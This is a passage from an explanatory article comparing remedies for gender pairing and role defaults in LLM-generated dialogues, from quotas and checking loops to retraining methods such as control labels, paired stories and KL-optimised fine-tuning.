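Anyone with access to a model can test the count, the request for balance and the temperature, if that setting is available. Testing the effects of training requires an open model such as OLMo 2. The result might not apply to GPT-4o, and outside researchers can't check because OpenAI has not released versions of that model from earlier stages of training.

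## Assigning gender outside the model, checking and retraining

A developer can remove the pairing default without knowing its cause. A program can choose both speakers' genders and put them in the prompt, so that the model no longer chooses them. Developers can also let the model choose and have a second model check each dialogue, or retrain the model to choose differently.

### Drawing both genders before the model writes

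Language models are bad at making random choices, so the simplest method is to have ordinary software assign each speaker's gender at random, with equal odds. The proportions would be right only on average, though. In a set of 100 dialogues, the number of mixed pairs would usually fall between 40 and 60, but a quota removes this variation.

The quota in this table covers 100 dialogues between an expert and a learner. It balances gender across roles and speaking order, and reserves four dialogues for a non-binary speaker.

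| Expert | Learner | Expert speaks first | Learner speaks first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Woman | Man | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Man | Woman | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Man | Man | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Non-binary person | Woman | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-binary person | Man | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman | Non-binary person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Man | Non-binary person | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 200 speakers are 98 women, 98 men and 4 non-binary people. Of the 96 dialogues without a non-binary speaker, 48 are mixed, so the pairing correlation is 0. The man is the expert in half of the mixed dialogues and the woman in the other half, so there is no role difference. A publisher that wanted more conversations between women could raise the total in the first row and keep the two mixed rows equal.

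The program shuffles the 100 combinations and gives one to each scene. Without shuffling, the experts might all be female in scenes about medicine and all male in scenes about cars. The prompt then states each speaker's gender and role. After the model writes the dialogue, the program extracts the genders from the text and compares them with the quota. If a source conversation already makes a speaker's gender clear, as some in *DailyDialog* do, the program should keep that gender and use the remaining scenes to fill the quota.

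Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, assigned genders at random on a large scale. Their system generates conversations between a chatbot and a second model that plays a human user, and they used these conversations to test how well other models judge chatbots. They took the user's description, or persona, from a public collection of gender-neutral personas. The scenes in their collection were 54% male and 46% neutral, so they kept only the neutral ones. They then drew "male" or "female" at random for each user. The prompt included an instruction to use this label if the language required a gender and nothing else supplied one. The system produced 38,400 conversations from 400 scenes, in Chinese, English, German, French, Portuguese and Spanish.

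Mendonça and colleagues intended the random labels to reduce gender bias, but they didn't measure whether the labels did so. They don't report how often the text matched the label, or which genders the model would have chosen without one. Each conversation also has only one human speaker, so there are no male-female pairs to count.

One published conversation shows how an assigned gender can get lost. The user, a woman, says in Portuguese that *precisamos ser mais cuidadosas* ("we need to be more careful"), with a feminine ending. The chatbot later says that it is better to be *mais cauteloso* ("more cautious"), with a masculine ending. This may just be the usual form for general advice, but the chatbot had no access to the gender label. A system that assigns genders should pass them to every model that writes or edits the lines.

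### What naming a gender can trigger

A quota can make a woman the expert in a conversation about mortgages, but it doesn't determine whether she talks about interest rates or about how her clients feel. Stating her gender may even prompt the model to use a stereotype.

The best evidence of this comes from *Once Upon a Bias*, which analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models. The requests differed only in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and relationships). Words for assertiveness were 18.9% more common, and words for sociability were 14.4% less common. All 15 models with enough usable stories shifted the balance towards agency for sons, although the shift for Mistral 7B was small enough to be due to chance.

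These differences are consistent but small. Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand, about one extra word for every two 200-word stories. The counts cover every character in a story, and the prompt specified the listener's gender, not the hero's. Assigning a gender to a speaker in a dialogue could have a larger or smaller effect.

Assigning a speaker's gender outside the model doesn't necessarily lead to more stereotyping than letting the model pick it. Once a speaker is named Susan, the model can base a stereotype on her gender, whoever chose the name. No study cited here compares the two cases.

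A developer could avoid the problem by assigning genders at random after the model has written the lines, though this method is untested. The model would write for "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and the program would then give each speaker a gender and a matching name. The genders could not influence lines that already existed, so any stereotyped way of talking would go to men and women equally often. The method would be easier to use in English than in Italian or Polish, where a model would have to adjust the word endings afterwards and might change more than the endings.

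Another option is to state the genders and add instructions about roles. *From Individuals to Interactions* proposes a prompt with instructions not to assign social roles or expertise by gender, to give every character equal agency and a full range of emotions, and to avoid gendered descriptions unless they are necessary to the plot. These instructions concern roles and portrayal, so they would complement a quota for pairs.

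### Sending a dialogue back for rewriting

Assigned genders also give a second model something definite to check. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* used such a check to create meeting transcripts in many languages:

1. GPT-4o received a scenario and wrote the conversation. In one scenario, a man, a woman and a person whose gender isn't clear discuss the launch of a new soap.
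2. A separate call to GPT-4o compared the conversation with the scenario, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on whether the genders were right.
3. If the verdict was negative, GPT-4o rewrote the conversation using the explanation as feedback.
4. After three or four rounds, when most transcripts had passed, native speakers corrected the remaining errors.

The need for several rounds suggests that GPT-4o didn't always follow the genders it was given. However, the paper doesn't report how many transcripts failed the first check or how many errors the native speakers found at the end, so it's unclear how much the loop helped.

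The researchers did measure the effect of a different remedy, which they call guardrails: instructions for handling gender in a particular language, which a developer adds to the prompt. They began with a style guide for inclusive writing in each of 42 languages and dialects, then asked ten native speakers of each how far they agreed with it. The average rating was 4.2 out of 5. German speakers were less convinced, mainly because they disagreed about the asterisk in forms such as *Kolleg\*innen*, which includes colleagues of any gender. The revised German instructions recommend neutral words such as *Team* where possible, and the asterisk only if the user has already used it.

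GPT-4o summarised 20 transcripts in each of 27 languages, with and without the guardrails. Three native speakers of each language judged the summaries.

| Native speakers' judgement | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Summary assumes a gender without evidence | 70% | 24% |
| Summary gives someone the wrong gender | 26% | 14% |
| Average quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The 70% probably overstates how often an ordinary summary would assume a gender, because every summary prompt included an instruction to specify the gender of all participants, even though some transcripts were deliberately unclear about a participant's gender. Part of the improvement may therefore come from guardrails that discouraged the model from following this instruction too literally.

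Wrong genders are more relevant to a system that has already assigned the speakers' genders, but the results for these errors were less consistent. The error rate fell in only 54% of the languages, and it rose sharply in Russian. GPT-4o, which also judged the summaries, wrongly rated the Russian ones as improved. Its agreement with the majority of native speakers was only 0.14 on wrong genders and 0.42 on unsupported assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rewriting loop that relies on a similar judge could approve many dialogues with the wrong genders.

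Even so, comparing the finished text with a stated label is a sensible safeguard. It might have caught the error in the localisation study's German and Italian biographies, which described a non-binary speaker as a man.

Checking dialogues one at a time is a poor way to correct either default, because both show up only across a whole corpus. Suppose men are the experts in half of the mixed dialogues, and a checker rejects every dialogue in which a man explains something to a woman. If the model swaps the roles in each rejected dialogue, women will be the experts in every mixed dialogue. The checker should instead compare each dialogue with the roles assigned to it under the quota.

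Rewriting also requires more model calls. *MEDAL* used a similar loop, in which a judging model could reject the user's first line up to ten times and each later line up to five times. Mendonça and colleagues report just under four times as many model calls in total. The judge checked for natural language and suitable behaviour, not gender, and it still accepted conversations in which the supposed human began acting like the chatbot. A stronger model later removed 6.4% of all the conversations, mostly for this reason.

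A model can also review its own answer from several points of view. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, had models reason as a man, as a woman and from a neutral viewpoint, then compare the results over several rounds to correct biased judgements. This reduced bias on two standard tests more than existing prompting methods did. The tests measure bias in models' judgements, so they don't show whether the method would change who appears in a dialogue.

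### Swapping the speakers' genders

Swapping genders can reveal whether a model gives men and women different roles. A researcher generates a dialogue with Speaker 1 as a man and Speaker 2 as a woman, then swaps the genders and generates it again, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The prompt should not specify the role being tested, such as which speaker is the expert.

If Speaker 1 is the expert both times, the scene or the speaking order probably determined the role. If the man is the expert both times, the role switched speakers when the genders were swapped. Suppose that, across 100 scenes, the expert in both versions is the same speaker in 70, the man in 22 and the woman in 8. The role difference is (22 − 8) / 100, or +0.14, with a 95% range of about +0.04 to +0.24.

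Some roles will move by chance, because a model rarely writes the same dialogue twice. Chance should move them towards men and women equally often, but a single pair of dialogues is still weak evidence. For this reason, *Once Upon a Bias* used five stories for each version of a request. Exchanging the speakers' genders does nothing when both are women, so a test of same-gender pairs would have to change both speakers to men.

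Wei, Abdullah and Huang (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias via Fostering Exploratory Thinking in LLMs*, found that models often changed the plot substantially even when asked to change only the main character's gender. They kept only pairs of stories with enough wording in common, which suited their purpose of creating matched training examples. A test for stereotypes should keep the divergent pairs, since plot changes made because the hero is now a woman are evidence of stereotyping.

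The comparison should cover the specific roles given to men and women as well as general tone. *Learning from Red Teaming* (2023) used prompts designed to provoke gender bias and scored how positive the replies sounded. Replies about women scored higher than those about men, with or without the researchers' remedies for bias. The researchers suggest that models often explicitly rejected stereotypes about women but let similar ones about men pass. A higher score for women therefore didn't mean the models portrayed women better.

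Swapping the speakers' genders is mainly useful for detecting role defaults. It can't correct a pairing default, because a mixed pair is still mixed after both speakers change gender.

### Retraining on the LIGHT dialogues

Before models could follow detailed instructions, developers who wanted different dialogue usually had to change the training. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020, first released in 2019) is an early example. The researchers compared six collections of dialogue by counting gendered words such as "king" and "she". In LIGHT, a set of conversations for a fantasy adventure game, 73% of the gendered words were male, the highest share of the six. In DailyDialog, 59% were.

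People hired online wrote LIGHT by inventing characters, describing them in short personas, and then playing them in pairs. The collection had 258 male characters, 159 female ones and 1,460 whose gender wasn't stated. The personas mentioned men nearly three times as often as women, and many of the women were described in terms of their husbands. In one conversation, a wife described as spending her days cooking and cleaning talks to a merchant almost entirely about cleaning.

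The researchers then trained a small model on these conversations and compared its replies with the ones people had written. When the human reply contained female words but no male ones, the model still used male words nearly 78% of the time. One of its replies gave the speaker's name as Abigail and then described her as the king.

Dinan and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the bias in its data. The 78% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it covers only cases where the person used no male words. A model that copied the overall share of 73%, regardless of what the person wrote, would also use mostly male words in these cases.

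They tried three remedies:

- **Swapping words.** A program copied every dialogue and exchanged gendered words using a list, so "grandmother" became "grandfather". This can produce ungrammatical sentences, and the list was incomplete. In the 2019 version of the study, Dinan and colleagues note that it left out "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT.
- **Collecting new data.** People rewrote existing personas with the opposite gender and invented new characters. Despite instructions to be diverse and avoid stereotypes, they created three times as many new men as women, so the researchers discarded the new men. They ended up with 2,629 additional characters and 507 new dialogues, about 6% of the size of the original set.
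- **Adding control labels.** During training, each reply came with a label showing whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither. The developer could then choose a label to control the model's replies.

The model that combined all three remedies did best. A program classed 10.4% of that model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the original model and 13.0% for the human replies. When the model was given the label for no gendered words, people found it harder to guess the speaker's gender but found the conversation just as engaging.

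Part of this success came from extra information. When comparing the models, the researchers gave those with control labels the correct label for each human reply, which indicated the kinds of gendered words to use. The measures also count gendered words regardless of the characters' roles, so a queen who embroiders all day adds as many female words as a queen who leads an army.

Word swapping is the most tempting of these methods for a dialogue corpus because every line then appears once from a man and once from a woman. That would remove differences between their parts, but mixed pairs would stay mixed, as they do when swapping in a test. A corpus of 100 male-female dialogues would become one of 200. To create same-gender pairs, the program would have to change only one speaker in some of the copies, and a simple word list can't identify which words refer to that speaker.

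### Paired stories and matching predictions

Newer methods have models produce some of their own training material. Wei and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each write 5,000 pairs of morally ambiguous stories that were meant to differ only in the main character's gender. The models then judged whether each character had acted morally. In one pair, a programmer waits for a team leader who is always late, even though a deadline is close. One model judged this immoral when the programmer was a man named Alex but moral when she was a woman named Ava.

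When the two verdicts differed, the researchers gave the model both stories and both verdicts and had it write a balanced assessment of each story. They used these assessments for further training. One method was fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour a better answer over a worse one, in this case the balanced assessment over the original verdict.

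The training made moral judgements of men and women more consistent. It also reduced bias in tests of what a pronoun refers to and in multiple-choice questions, without harming general knowledge. But the models learned to assess characters that a story had already gendered. The tests don't show whether the models would choose different genders for new characters or give them different parts.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes training that deals more directly with what follows a stated gender. It uses prompts that are identical except for a term such as "man" or "woman", and penalises differences in the model's predictions for the next word:

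loss = average distance between each prompt's predictions and the mean of all the predictions

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. Suppose a model predicts "explained" with 60% probability and "asked" with 40% after a man's name, and the reverse after a woman's. The loss is about 0.02, and it falls to 0 when the probabilities are the same after both names.

In principle, this could reduce role defaults in English dialogue, but it can't change the pairing, because it applies only after the prompt has stated a gender. In languages with gendered endings, such as Italian, it could cause grammatical errors unless the training exempted differences that the grammar requires.

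### Training towards a chosen distribution

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, trained models to produce a chosen proportion of men and women across many separate requests. Of the training methods, this is the closest to what correcting a pairing default requires. They used four small models from the Qwen and Llama families and 39 occupations in Britain and the United States.

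Their method has a short code for each gender and puts one at the start of every answer. One part of the training adjusts the probabilities of the codes to match a target, such as 50% each. The other part teaches the model to write an answer that fits its code. To answer a request, the model picks a code at random according to these probabilities, then writes the rest.

The next table shows the average error across the four models for American occupations with a target of half men and half women. An error of 0.30 means the share of men was typically 30 percentage points away from half. An error of 0.50 means every answer for an occupation had the same gender.

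| Method | Error in short answers | Error in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Request that states the target | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced examples | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Both fine-tuning and the new method came close to the target in short answers, where the model only had to supply a gender for the job. With 100 answers per occupation, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.04. The new method did better than fine-tuning overall, including for race and for matching real employment figures, but not for producing an equal split of men and women.

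DPO made every model choose a single gender for each occupation, even though its training examples were balanced. Jiang and colleagues explain that DPO pushes a model towards one best answer, which doesn't suit a task where the answers should vary. The result supports the suspicion that preference training can narrow a model's choices.

None of the methods worked well for stories about a day in someone's working life. The researchers suggest that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. Dialogues are also longer than one-word answers, so the good results for those answers may not carry over.

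The method isn't limited to two categories, so it could have separate codes for two women, two men and each order of a mixed pair. Nobody has reported trying this. It would serve the same purpose as a quota applied outside the model, but with more effort and less certainty. Unlike a quota, it would help people who type a request into a chatbot and have no program to draw the genders for them. Only someone with access to the model's internal parameters can retrain it this way, so most users of commercial models can't.

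Another possible approach is to change a model's internal numbers while it runs, but *Once Upon a Bias* found little support for it. In a small Llama model, the researchers could easily tell from these numbers whether a story was for a son or a daughter. They then replaced the numbers at one point in the prompt with those from the opposite request, at three depths in the model. This affected agency and communion words no more than random changes did.

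### The remedies compared

In this table, "by design" means that a result follows from the method itself, as long as the text matches the assigned genders. "Untested" means that no study cited here has measured the effect.

| Remedy | Pairing | Roles | Later changes of gender | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota drawn before writing | Fixed by design | Parts in the quota fixed by design; manner of speech untested | Not prevented | A short program |
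| Genders drawn after writing | Fixed by design | Untested | Untested | An extra editing step in some languages |
| Checking and rewriting | Untested | Untested | Untested | Up to about four times the model calls in *MEDAL* |
| Guardrails for each language | Untested | Untested | Wrong genders in summaries fell from 26% to 14% | Native speakers of each language |
| Swapping both speakers' genders | Mixed pairs stay mixed | Detects differences but doesn't remove them | Untested | At least twice as many dialogues |
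| Dinan and colleagues' combined training | Untested | Gendered words more balanced; parts untested | Untested | New data and retraining |
| Wei and colleagues' paired stories | Untested | Moral judgements more consistent; parts untested | Untested | Generated data and retraining |
| Jiang and colleagues' target distribution | Untested for pairs; worked for one person in short answers but not in stories | Untested | Untested | Retraining, with access to the model's parameters |
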